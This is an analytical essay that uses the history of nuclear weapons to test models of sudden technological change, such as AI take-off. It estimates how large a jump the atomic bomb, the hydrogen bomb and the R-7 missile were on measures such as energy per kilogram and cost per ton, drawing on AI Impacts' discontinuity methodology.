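# Nuclear history as a test for models of sudden technological change

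## What is a technological discontinuity, and what does it mean to test a model on one?

Nuclear weapons draw their energy from the nuclei of atoms, while earlier explosives drew it from chemical reactions. They were used in war less than seven years after the laboratory discovery behind them, and have since been the standard example of a technology that arrived suddenly. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) use this example to support opposing views. Some compare self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows explosively once it crosses a threshold. Others answer that nuclear weapons arrived less abruptly than it seems, or abruptly in a way that has no counterpart in AI. Judging between these views requires knowing exactly what was sudden about nuclear weapons and how to test a model of sudden change against their history.

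*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, explains why the history of other technologies is relevant to AI. If large jumps are common in that history, a jump in AI deserves a higher starting probability, which evidence about AI itself can then raise or lower. People who expect a jump in AI give reasons for it, for instance that conceptual fields advance in leaps, and researchers can check whether past jumps happened where those reasons would predict. AI Impacts also argues that if advanced AI comes through a large jump, it is more likely to shift power, to arrive sooner than predicted and to be dangerous. In that case, researchers should spend less effort on when present trends will reach human ability, and more on how to prepare or get a warning.

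### Nuclear terms and dates

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, into lighter ones. It usually begins when the nucleus absorbs a neutron, an uncharged particle. Fission releases energy and usually two or more new neutrons, according to *Fission (fissioning)*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Those neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, in a chain reaction. This is enormously faster than natural decay. Uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that reactors use as fuel, decays so slowly that half of any sample remains after about 700 million years, according to the NRC's *What is a Chain Reaction?*

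Whether a chain reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. k can be below 1 because some neutrons escape through the surface of the material and others are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, holds steady if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1. Even a small difference from 1 compounds over many generations of fissions. After a thousand generations, a k of 1.01 multiplies the number of fissions about 21,000 times, while a k of 0.99 cuts it to less than a twenty-thousandth. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can keep a chain reaction going by itself, which is the amount at which k reaches 1.

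Engineers express an explosion's yield, the energy it releases, as the mass of TNT (a common chemical explosive) that would release the same amount. By convention, a ton of TNT equals 4.184 billion joules; a kiloton is a thousand tons and a megaton is a million. An explosive's relative effectiveness factor is the mass of TNT that does the same work as one unit of mass of that explosive, so TNT has a factor of 1. In customary usage, an atomic bomb gets all its energy from fission, while a hydrogen bomb gets at least part of it from fusion, the joining of light nuclei. *The Effects of Nuclear War* notes in its glossary that these names are not strictly accurate, since both weapons release the energy of atomic nuclei.

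| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, find that uranium struck by neutrons turns into much lighter elements; Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explain the result as fission |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago runs the first controlled, self-sustaining chain reaction |
| July–August 1945 | The United States tests an atomic bomb, then drops one on Hiroshima (about 15 kilotons) and one on Nagasaki (about 20) |
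| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| November 1952 | The United States tests the first hydrogen bomb |
| 1957 | The Soviet Union flies the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile |

Physics History Network's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, a chronology from the American Institute of Physics, describes fission as "totally unanticipated", but the work that followed went in short steps. By March 1939, three teams, one in Paris and two in New York, had measured enough spare neutrons to make a chain reaction conceivable. In February 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated a theoretical critical mass for a bomb in Birmingham. In September 1941, Fermi built a trial pile of uranium and graphite, with disappointing results. The first reactor succeeded fifteen months later under the University of Chicago's football stadium, the site given in the US Office of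 Nuclear Energy's *10 Intriguing Facts About the World's First Nuclear Chain Reaction* (2017). Weapon yields were in the kilotons in 1950 and reached the megatons with fusion. Glasstone and Dolan recall in *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* that this change was large enough that the US government's handbook on the subject needed a new presentation by 1957.

### Four things that go by the name of "discontinuity"

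People arguing about this history often conflate a jump in performance, a threshold inside a device, a shift in power between states, and a surprise to forecasters.

AI Impacts uses "discontinuity" to mean a jump in performance far above what was expected from the past trend, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. Its study *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the first atomic bombs were roughly seven thousand years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. The study found no clear advance in the cost of a given amount of explosive energy, though the evidence was weak. Even in this sense of the word, then, whether the bomb was a discontinuity may depend on the measure used.

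A physical threshold is a property of a single device. Adding fissile material to a pile does little until the pile reaches critical mass, after which the reaction grows faster than the people who assembled it can respond. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) observes that the comparison with AI rests on this threshold, but that the threshold has little to do with the leap in explosive power, since chemical explosives also use chain reactions. The leap came from moving to a natural energy source of a much larger scale, with no alternatives in between. She checks this against the dates. Nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium was important until after the discovery of fission, and the first detonation followed within seven years. Even if bombs had grown steadily more powerful over that whole period, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress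 at the old rate.

Power between states can shift abruptly without a jump in weapon performance. The Soviet bomb of 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly, although it yielded about 22 kilotons, according to Peter Lobner's web history of the test, barely more than the Nagasaki bomb of four years earlier. A large jump in performance can also give a state only a limited advantage at first. Bomb performance leapt in 1945, but by a count that AI Impacts repeats, the United States had built only nine bombs by the end of its 1946 tests and had four left. A state with four bombs has a much smaller military advantage than a state with hundreds, and the American stockpile took years to grow.

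Surprise, finally, depends on who was forecasting and what they knew. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts of the Office of Reports and Estimates, the CIA branch responsible for judging when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. In October 1946 it gave a range of 1950 to 1953. By July 1948 it had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated that projection on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, denied a few weeks later that the test had taken the agency by surprise, on the grounds that the error was only a "few months". That is fair only if one counts from the earliest possible date, since the test came nearly four years before the most probable one.

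The atomic bomb of 1945 also surprised some audiences more than others. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists came to think nuclear weapons were plausible from about 1939, so many of them had six years' notice of a weapon that took the public by surprise.

### Measuring a jump in years

Only the jump in performance has a worked-out measuring procedure, which AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lays out. The researchers pick a measure, collect the best value known at each date, and estimate the rate of progress before the point in question. They then ask how many years the old trend would have needed to produce the new advance, and subtract the years that actually passed. For a linear trend that rises by *g* units a year, the size of the discontinuity is

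(new value − last value) / *g* − years elapsed.

In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new device now reaches 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the discontinuity is the natural logarithm of (new value / last value) divided by the yearly growth rate, minus the years elapsed.

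The choice between the two curves affects the size of the discontinuity. If the gain of two units a year in the example came from a rise from 400 to 600 over a century, an exponential through the same two points would grow by about 0.4% a year. It would need 71 years to get from 600 to 800, so the discontinuity would shrink from 95 years to 66. AI Impacts treats trends as linear if they do not curve upward and leans toward exponential in doubtful cases. It does not usually search for a better-fitting curve. It calculates the rate from only the first and last points of the period it has chosen. When progress speeds up, the researchers start a new trend at the third point rather than adopting the faster rate after one jump.

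Ten years of progress at once counts as a moderate discontinuity, and a hundred years counts as a large one. The calculation subtracts elapsed time, so a field that stands still for a century and then makes exactly a century's expected progress in one step has a discontinuity of zero.

No formula determines which measure of progress to use. Anyone can construct a measure that jumps, such as AI Impacts' example of the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street around the time her household found a cheap shop. The researchers tried to avoid measures of that kind, although they did look for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. Serious measures may also differ in how likely they are to jump. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress is smooth on whatever people care about most, because they search hard for improvements there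 and find many small ones. That would be consistent with nuclear weapons bringing a jump in energy per weight but not in energy per dollar.

The other judgement is whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a departure from it to mean anything. If the old data are sparse or erratic, almost any new point will miss the trend line. A researcher therefore decided whether each discontinuity clearly broke with an established trend, and AI Impacts calls those that did "robust". In cotton ginning, the removal of seeds from cotton fibre, for example, innovations of 1747 and 1788 each appear more than a thousand years ahead of trend in cotton ginned per person per day, but AI Impacts warns that this could easily reflect how little anyone knows about earlier machines.

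### Take-off, and what a test would involve

Forecasters use "take-off" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and call it "fast" or "slow" depending on how long it lasts. A fast take-off need not be one long discontinuity. If some measure of AI ability began doubling every month, the first points might count as discontinuities, but AI Impacts would soon draw a new, steeper trend, and later points would lie on it.

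A model of take-off, like any model of technical change, is a set of rules or equations with adjustable numbers called parameters. Calibration means choosing the parameters so that the model's output matches known data. Validation means checking the model against data that the modeller did not use to build or calibrate it. One way to validate a model is a hindcast, in which the modeller "forecasts" a past event using only what people knew before it happened.

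The *Great Eastern*, a British passenger steamship launched in 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship. A modeller could calibrate a growth curve on the Royal Navy's largest warships up to the early 1850s, extend it to 1858 as a hindcast, and validate it against the *Great Eastern*. An exponential curve fails this test badly, because on AI Impacts' figures the ship came around 400 years early. With a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, the ship came only 11 or 13 years early, depending on whether one measures tonnage or displacement. The hyperbola looks like the better model, and it also removes every jump of more than ten years from the navy's own record. But that record runs to 1876, so a modeller who chose the hyperbola for that reason would be relying on eighteen years of ships built after the *Great Eastern*, and the test would no longer be a true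 hindcast.

A technological discontinuity lies, by definition, far off the earlier trend, so any model that merely extends the trend will fail, and we learn nothing new from that failure. A model of sudden change has to produce the jump from something else, such as a physical mechanism or a surge of spending, and its results then depend a great deal on when the hindcast begins. In 1937 physicists knew that nuclei held enormous energy but had no clear way to release it. By the spring of 1940 they had fission, the neutron measurements and the Frisch–Peierls calculation. A model that starts from 1940 is therefore given most of what was surprising as input and doesn't have to predict it.

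The CIA's analysts had to calibrate a real forecast on a single case. According to Steury, they judged in June 1947 that the Soviet Union had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one in Chicago in December 1942. For a worst case, they assumed that it would proceed from there at the American pace. The Americans had needed about thirty-one months to get from that reactor to their first test, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet test came about five months before that. Steury notes that the American timeline did not account for information that became public after the war, espionage, the help of German scientists, or the certainty that a bomb would work. Only the United States had built a bomb by 1947, so the analysts could not compare its programme with a second one to learn how much such timelines vary.

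## How large a jump was the atomic bomb?

Testing a model of sudden change against 1945 requires a number for the size of the change, and that number varies widely with the measure used. The atomic bomb was about 2,400 times as powerful as the best chemical explosive by weight, but at first it was probably little or no improvement in explosive power per dollar.

### Energy per kilogram

AI Impacts bases its estimate of about seven thousand years on an exponential trend and three data points. Gunpowder, in about the year 800, has a relative effectiveness factor of 0.5, half that of TNT. Hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful explosive before the bomb, has a factor of 1.85 and enters the series in 1942. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 has a factor of about 4,500.

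1. From 800 to 1942 the factor grew 3.7 times. The natural logarithm of 3.7 is 1.308, and dividing it by 1,142 years gives a growth rate of 0.115% a year. At that rate the factor doubles every 605 years.
2. The bomb's factor was 4,500 / 1.85, or about 2,430 times the previous best. The natural logarithm of 2,430 is about 7.80.
3. Dividing 7.80 by the yearly rate gives about 6,805 years of progress.
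4. Three years had passed since 1942, which leaves about 6,800.

AI Impacts left out many improvements between 800 and 1942, but this doesn't affect the growth rate, which depends only on the first and last points. It did check that no explosive before the bomb had a higher factor than hexanitrobenzene.

The figure of 6,800 years is approximate. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, rounds the same history to a rise from about 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, which gives 5,600 years. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an earlier estimate of around 6,000 years from Grace's research. An error of a factor of two in the bomb's yield or weight would shift the answer by another 605 years.

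The shape of the trend matters far more than any of this. On a straight line from 0.5 to 1.85, the factor rises by about 0.0012 a year, and reaching 4,500 would take 3.8 million years. AI Impacts reports the linear result only as "over three thousand years", which is true but a huge understatement. A quantity that has risen less than fourfold in eleven centuries fits a straight line about as well as an exponential, so we can't really use the old data to choose between the exponential estimate of seven thousand years and the linear estimate of 3.8 million.

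Leaving out gunpowder shrinks the estimated jump instead, because chemical explosives improved faster once chemists began making new ones. Nitroglycerine dates from 1847 and is about one and a half times as effective as TNT. An exponential trend from nitroglycerine to hexanitrobenzene grows by 0.22% a year, which reduces the jump to about 3,500 years. AI Impacts also gets more than 3,000 years without gunpowder.

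None of these choices changes the basic finding. For the bomb to count as less than a hundred years of progress, explosives would have had to be doubling in effectiveness about every nine years before 1945, which is much faster than any rate in the record.

The size of the jump also depends on what is weighed. The factor of 4,500 divides the yield by the weight of the whole bomb, while the factors for chemical explosives leave out the casing. AI Impacts says this "modestly" understates the jump. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) estimates that plutonium was about three million times as explosive as TNT by weight. Using that figure in the same calculation gives about 12,500 years, a larger difference than "modestly" suggests. But an aircraft has to carry the whole bomb, so 4,500 is more useful for judging what the weapon could do.

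### Energy per dollar

AI Impacts suggests that energy per dollar may be a better measure of progress than energy per unit of weight if the aim is to make explosions cheaper, and the atomic bomb shows no jump by that measure. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that one more Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton, and ammonium nitrate, a common ingredient of wartime bombs, about $5,600. Dividing the cost of the whole American programme by the yield of the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests gives about $111,000 per ton.

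These figures are shaky, starting with the price of the additional bomb, which comes from an anecdote. Just before take-off for Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb cost, and Sweeney answered, "About $25 million." AI Impacts converts this to $335 million in 2014 dollars and divides by 20 kilotons. For the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, Ord divides the operating costs of the uranium plants by the roughly three bombs' worth of material they had made by the end of 1945, and gets $97 million per bomb. Converted to 2014 dollars at the same rate and divided by a yield of 15 kilotons, that is about $87,000 per ton, five times the Nagasaki figure.

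The prices used for conventional explosives are also flawed. The TNT price, 44 cents a pound, comes from congressional hearings in 1918, but AI Impacts treats it as a 1920 price. American consumer prices rose by about a third between those years, so using the right date would raise the TNT figure to nearly $14,000 a ton. For ammonium nitrate, the same hearings gave a range of 10 to 15.5 cents a pound. AI Impacts used the bottom of the range; the top would give about $8,700 a ton. Both prices cover only the raw material, without the casing or fuse, while the nuclear figures include more. Correcting all this would make the atomic bomb look more cost-effective by comparison. But the United States was buying explosives for the First World War in 1918, and may have paid more than it did in 1945.

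Errors of this size could easily reverse a gap of 1.6 times, so we don't know whether the bomb was somewhat cheaper or more expensive than TNT. But they can't plausibly hide a gain anywhere near 2,400 times. Ord also concludes that there was no discontinuity in explosive power per dollar, but he relies on Grace's figures, so his agreement adds little independent evidence.

The bomb did become much cheaper per ton later. AI Impacts derives a cost of roughly $400 per ton from a 2013 American plan to build about 3,000 weapons for $60 billion. That is about a fortieth of the 1946 figure for an additional bomb. The estimate is very rough, since some of those weapons may have been refurbished old ones, but if it is anywhere near right, most of the saving came after 1946.

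### The largest explosion

The jump also looks much smaller if one compares the bomb with the largest explosions people had caused before it. In December 1917 a munitions ship blew up in the harbour of Halifax, Nova Scotia, with a force commonly estimated at about 2.9 kilotons. The Nagasaki bomb, at about 20 kilotons, was about seven times as powerful.

Converting the sevenfold rise into years of progress would require a trend, and accidental explosions provide a poor one because their size depends on what a ship happened to be carrying. But ordinary growth could produce a sevenfold rise much more easily than a larger one. If the record had been doubling about every 35 years, the rise would represent slightly less than a hundred years of progress.

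### Destruction per aircraft and per dollar

The area that a blast flattens grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield, because a single huge explosion wastes much of its energy on the centre. One 20-kiloton explosion therefore flattens about as much ground as 740 well-spaced one-ton explosions, although it releases as much energy as 20,000 of them. The Nagasaki bomb's weight in hexanitrobenzene would have released about as much energy as eight tons of TNT, enough for eight one-ton explosions. So for a given weight of bombs, the atomic bomb's advantage was about 2,400 times in energy but about 90 times in area.

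Comparing Hiroshima with the firebombing of Tokyo takes account of fire as well as blast. Ord gives 100,000 deaths for the Tokyo raid of March 1945, against 70,000 immediate deaths at Hiroshima and 140,000 within five months. About 280 American bombers attacked Tokyo, or roughly 360 deaths per aircraft. A single aircraft dropped the Hiroshima bomb, so by this count the attack was about 200 to 400 times as deadly per aircraft. Including the two observation aircraft that flew alongside lowers the ratio to between 65 and 130. The ratio also depends on the city. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, but by Ord's figures it killed about 60% as many people, because the location was less suited to the attack.

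The atomic bomb had no clear advantage in cost per death. The whole programme cost $1.83 billion up to the end of the war, and by Ord's figures the two bombs killed about 224,000 people within five months, if Nagasaki's share of 60% held over that period. That is about $8,200 per death in the money of the time. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* (Christiano 2018) compares this with an estimated average of £5,000 per death for conventional firebombing, which it tentatively converts to $10,000. But Ord notes that the wartime exchange rate was four dollars to the pound. If the estimate is in wartime pounds, it should be $20,000, and the atomic bomb cost less than half as much per death as conventional firebombing, even with the whole programme included.

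The Tokyo raid, however, cost far less per death than the average. The full price of all 280 bombers, at roughly $600,000 each, was about $170 million, or $1,700 per death. Most of the aircraft returned and flew more missions, so the raid's real cost was probably lower, even with fuel and bombs added. The atomic programme cost about five times that $1,700 per death. An additional Nagasaki-type bomb, at Sweeney's figure of $25 million, would have cost about $300 per death before counting the aircraft, which may or may not be less than the true cost per death of the Tokyo raid.

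| Measure | Before the bomb | Atomic bomb, 1945–46 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TNT equivalent per kg, whole bomb | 1.85 (hexanitrobenzene) | 4,500 | 2,400 times better; about 6,800 years on an exponential trend |
| TNT equivalent per kg, plutonium only | 1.85 | about 3 million | 1.6 million times better; about 12,500 years |
| Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, one more bomb (2014 dollars) | $10,500 (TNT) | $16,800 | 1.6 times dearer, within the range of error |
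| Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, whole programme (2014 dollars) | $10,500 (TNT) | $111,000 | 11 times dearer |
| Largest single explosion | 2.9 kilotons (Halifax) | 20 kilotons | 7 times larger |
| Deaths per attacking aircraft | about 360 (Tokyo) | 70,000–140,000 (Hiroshima) | 200–400 times more |
| Cost per death, whole programme (1940s dollars) | about $1,700 (Tokyo, rough upper estimate) | about $8,200 | about 5 times dearer |
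| Cost per death, one more bomb (1940s dollars) | about $1,700 (Tokyo, rough upper estimate) | about $300, without aircraft | unclear |

### What caused the jump?

Grace lists four features of nuclear weapons that could be related to the jump: a new source of energy, massive investment, late understanding, and a threshold mechanism. We can test each by imagining the history without it and asking whether the jump in energy per kilogram would have been smaller.

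A jump of this kind required the new energy source. AI Impacts reproduces a table of the energy stored in different materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and the highest chemical entry, compressed hydrogen, holds 142. The lowest nuclear entry, the decay of tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen), is about 580,000, with nothing listed in between, and uranium fission is about 80 million. More money or better chemists could have improved chemical explosives, but not by a factor of 4,500.

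The gap doesn't fully explain the size of the jump, though. The Nagasaki bomb released about 19,000 megajoules per kilogram of its total weight, 4,500 times as much as TNT. That is inside the supposedly empty range, because most of the bomb's weight was not nuclear fuel. A worse bomb could in principle have released even less energy per kilogram, perhaps just more than TNT. AI Impacts gives the example of land-speed records, where turbojet cars can go fundamentally faster than cars with internal combustion engines, but the first turbojets to take the lead were only slightly faster and then kept improving.

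AI Impacts argues that the bomb was different because a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass. This threshold meant that very weak bombs were "basically out", and the first one to work had to be powerful. In a comment on the article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that this isn't really true, because the United States later built the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon with a yield of about ten tons, well within the range of conventional explosions. A commenter pointed out in reply that the argument depends on energy per kilogram, and by that measure the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons. The commenter also asked whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to make in 1945. Nobody has a reason to build a weak bomb first if it costs as much as a strong one.

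I don't think the size of the jump depends much on who is right about this, because the old trend was so slow that almost any nuclear weapon would have broken it.

At the old rate, a century of progress brought an improvement of only about 12%. To stay within a hundred years of the trend, a bomb as heavy as Nagasaki's could have yielded no more than about nine tons of TNT, instead of 20,000. A bomb with the same weight and a tenth of the yield would still have been about 4,800 years ahead. The threshold may well explain why the jump came in one step. But as Grace argued from the dates, several steps between 1938 and 1945 would have been nearly as abrupt by historical standards.

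Investment affected the date of the bomb more than the size of the jump. Ord puts the $1.83 billion that the United States spent up to August 1945 at about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Other estimates run from $20 billion to $26 billion in 2014 dollars. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of American GDP, and the project employed about 125,000 people that June. About two-thirds of the money went on building plants rather than running them. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where most of the plants separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, received 60% of the total. The plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State received 20%, and the laboratory at Los Alamos, which developed the bombs, received 4%.

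This money came suddenly. The government spent about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after. Had it kept to the slower pace, the bomb would have come later but need not have been weaker. Later programmes support this. AI Impacts notes that they cost other countries much less than the Manhattan Project cost the United States, yet the first Soviet bomb was no weaker than the American ones. Delaying the first American bomb until 1975 would have reduced its 6,800-year lead over the trend by only 30 years.

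AI Impacts suggests that heavy spending could instead explain why the bomb was *not* a jump in cost-effectiveness. If nuclear weapons were potentially very cheap for their power, the United States could pay extra to get them sooner, and might have kept doing so until they were only about as cost-effective as older weapons. The programme did pay for speed by pursuing several ways of separating uranium at once, and the two largest plants for this took half the budget. But AI Impacts also describes the spending as close to the most the country could afford, which Ord's comparisons contradict. The bomb cost about as much as nine days of the war, and less than the United States spent on small arms.

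Bad forecasts are another likely reason for the high cost. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee, which studied whether a bomb was feasible, estimated that each one would cost $1.4 million to produce and yield 3.6 kilotons. That is about $390 per ton of TNT equivalent, less than half of what TNT had cost in 1918. Ord calculates that the actual operating cost per uranium bomb was about 70 times the committee's estimate. Haste surely explains some of the difference, but the estimate was also too low to be achieved with the technology of 1945.

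The notice was short because physicists recognised fission late. According to Ord, Enrico Fermi's team split uranium atoms in 1934 without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that nuclei might be breaking apart, but she had no proof and her proposal had little influence. When news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. If physicists had understood fission in 1934, they would have had several more years to work on a bomb and governments would have had more time to prepare for it, but the first bomb would still have drawn on the same source of energy.

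We can also check the late-understanding explanation against cost figures. If people discovered nuclear weapons well after they became worth building, the first ones should have been much better value than existing weapons. The figures don't show this, which counts somewhat against the explanation. However, paying for speed could have used up the advantage, and the figures are too poor to settle the matter.

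The Second World War made nearly every weapon more valuable to the countries fighting, which helps explain why the United States spent so much on the bomb so soon. AI Impacts treats the war's start within a year of the discovery of fission as a coincidence. A model that reproduces the date of the bomb from trends in science or industry alone would therefore be right partly by luck.

### Which jump should a model reproduce?

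Energy per kilogram shows the clearest break with the past, but the size of that break came mostly from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. A model of research and investment cannot derive that gap, so the modeller has to supply it. If the model then produces a jump equal to several thousand years of progress, this mainly confirms that the modeller entered the right physics.

Energy per kilogram is also a feature of the product, and such features tend to jump. Grace distinguishes them, with examples such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, from other measures of progress. The 16 product features in the AI Impacts collection had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, including doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the 22 other measures. A model of how people improve what they most care about should do better on energy per dollar, for which it would predict no great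 jump in 1945. But the data include only one doubtful price for each explosive and no earlier trend, so almost any model that predicts no great jump would pass.

Neither measure is quite right for a model of war or of power between states. One commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that cost per ton of TNT hides the important difference, just as measuring an advanced AI's power in operations per second would. Conventional bombing could deliver more destructive power than the atomic bombs did, but it took whole campaigns, while each atomic attack was a single mission. The commenter proposes measuring the time needed to destroy a target.

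The result by that measure depends on whether one counts destruction per flight or the rate of bomb production. An atomic bomber could destroy a city in one flight, but Ord reports estimates from shortly after the war that put production at six uranium bombs and 10 to 12 plutonium bombs a year. At that rate the United States could have attacked a new city about once every three weeks. Another commenter adds that only large, slow aircraft could carry the first bombs, which were very heavy, and that these aircraft got through in 1945 because nobody was watching for them. Against a determined defence, the advantage per aircraft would have been smaller.

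The best target for a model is probably the combination of a gain of thousands of times per kilogram, perhaps hundreds of times per aircraft, and little or none per dollar. To reproduce it, a model needs separate variables for how powerful a weapon is, what it costs and how quickly a country can make more. A model with a single variable for "capability" could only show 1945 as an enormous jump or hardly any jump. Ord suggests that other transformative technologies may also leap on some measures while progressing gradually on others that matter just as much.

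## Which later nuclear developments were also sudden?

Of the nuclear developments after 1945, only the intercontinental missile clearly jumped ahead of an old trend as the atomic bomb had. The hydrogen bomb released hundreds of times as much energy as the bombs of 1945, but nuclear weapons were already improving so quickly that it came only a few years ahead of the trend. The Soviet bomb of 1949 performed no better than the American one, but it ended the US monopoly years before most American forecasters expected.

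### The hydrogen bomb

The first American hydrogen bomb test, Mike, yielded 10.4 megatons at the start of November 1952 (Norris, Cochran and Arkin, *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*). That is about 500 times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, which *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?* (Park, 2023) puts at 21 kilotons. Bravo, in March 1954, yielded 15 megatons and remains the largest American explosion.

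The bomb of 1945 stands out most in energy per kilogram, so the comparison needs weights as well as yields. Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, divides the Hiroshima bomb's 15 kilotons by its 4,400 kilograms. The table does the same for later weapons, using commonly quoted weights. Mike's weight includes the equipment around it because it was a test installation that could not be dropped from an aircraft.

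| Weapon | Date | Yield | Weight (tonnes) | Tons of TNT equivalent per kg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiroshima bomb | August 1945 | 15 kilotons | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Nagasaki bomb | August 1945 | 21 kilotons | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Mike | November 1952 | 10.4 megatons | about 74 | 140 |
| B18, the largest American fission bomb | November 1952 (test) | 500 kilotons | 3.9 | 130 |
| Bravo | March 1954 | 15 megatons | 10.7 | 1,400 |
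| B17 and B24 bombs | 1954–55 | 10–20 megatons | 19 | 500–1,000 |
| B41, the most powerful American bomb in service | about 1960 | 25 megatons | 4.8 | 5,200 |
| Largest Soviet test | October 1961 | 50 megatons | 27 | 1,900 |

The old trend in chemical explosives is no longer a useful baseline for nuclear weapons. By that standard, Mike was another enormous jump, because it released 31 times as much energy per kilogram as the Nagasaki bomb, an increase that would have taken about 3,000 years at the old rate. But any bomb that doubled the Nagasaki figure would also count as 600 years early, and fission bombs had doubled it almost five times by the end of 1952.

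Fission bombs of the same period make a better comparison. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American weapons work after the war, developed high-yield fission bombs in parallel with hydrogen bombs. About two weeks after Mike, it tested the B18, which released nearly as much energy per kilogram. Between the Nagasaki bomb and the B18, energy per kilogram doubled about every year and a half, and Mike was roughly on that trend. Bravo, tested sixteen months later, released ten times as much energy per kilogram as Mike. That put it a little less than four years ahead of the trend, short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity.

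This result depends on a trend with only two points, one of which came after Mike, so nobody could have drawn the line in October 1952. Still, Bravo would be a large jump only if the trend were much slower. The hydrogen bomb looks more like part of the faster progress that began in 1945. Grace finds the same pattern in some of her other cases. The first large Egyptian pyramid was a jump in building height, but it also began a century of much faster growth. In nuclear weapons the fast growth lasted about fifteen years. Energy per kilogram doubled about every three and a half years between Bravo and the B41, and no later weapon is known to have exceeded the B41's figure.

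The result is slightly different if we measure the size of the largest explosion. The previous record was a 225-kiloton American test in May 1951. Mike came about eight years earlier than expected from the trend between the Nagasaki bomb and that test. But part of the 1951 test's energy came from fusion. If we exclude that test, the previous record was 81 kilotons, and Mike was about 19 years early. So the hydrogen bomb may be a moderate discontinuity on this measure, depending on whether we count the 1951 test as an early hydrogen bomb.

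The total energy of the American arsenal rose even more steeply. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives 73 megatons for 1953 and 17,546 for 1957, a 240-fold increase, while the number of weapons rose less than fivefold. But the total had already been growing about 2.6-fold a year since 1945, and at that pace it would have reached the 1957 figure less than two years after 1957. The total later fell from about 20,500 megatons in 1960 to about 10,900 in 1961, which Norris and colleagues attribute mainly to the retirement of one type of bomb, the B36. A few very large bombs held about half of the arsenal's energy, so a single decision to retire them could reverse years of growth.

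Experts did not foresee in 1945 how powerful the hydrogen bomb would be, but by 1949 they had a good idea. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the first atomic bombs to yield 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, which was about right, and thought that they might "ultimately" reach 100,000 tons (Groves 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). Mike, the first hydrogen bomb test, exceeded that a hundredfold within eight years. In October 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers described a possible hydrogen bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs and 20 to 100 times the area of damage. The second range follows from the first, because the area grows with the two-thirds power of the yield. Mike fell comfortably within both. The advisers were much less sure whether anyone could build such a weapon at all, and Mike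 came just three years later.

The designers of the Bravo test predicted a yield of five to six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, but the actual yield was two and a half to three times as high. The extra yield contributed to severe radioactive contamination. The error was far smaller than the 300-fold gain in energy per kilogram since 1945, but it was large for people who had designed the device and needed to predict only one number about it.

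### The intercontinental missile

The Soviet R-7 missile made its first successful long-range flight on 21 August 1957, from Baikonur, in what is now Kazakhstan, to the Kamchatka peninsula. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that such a missile could carry a weapon across the Atlantic at about 10,000 knots (nautical miles per hour). The previous jump in the series was the Lockheed Constellation, a 1945 airliner, at 288 knots. AI Impacts estimates that the R-7 was about 500 years ahead of the trend, and at least 100.

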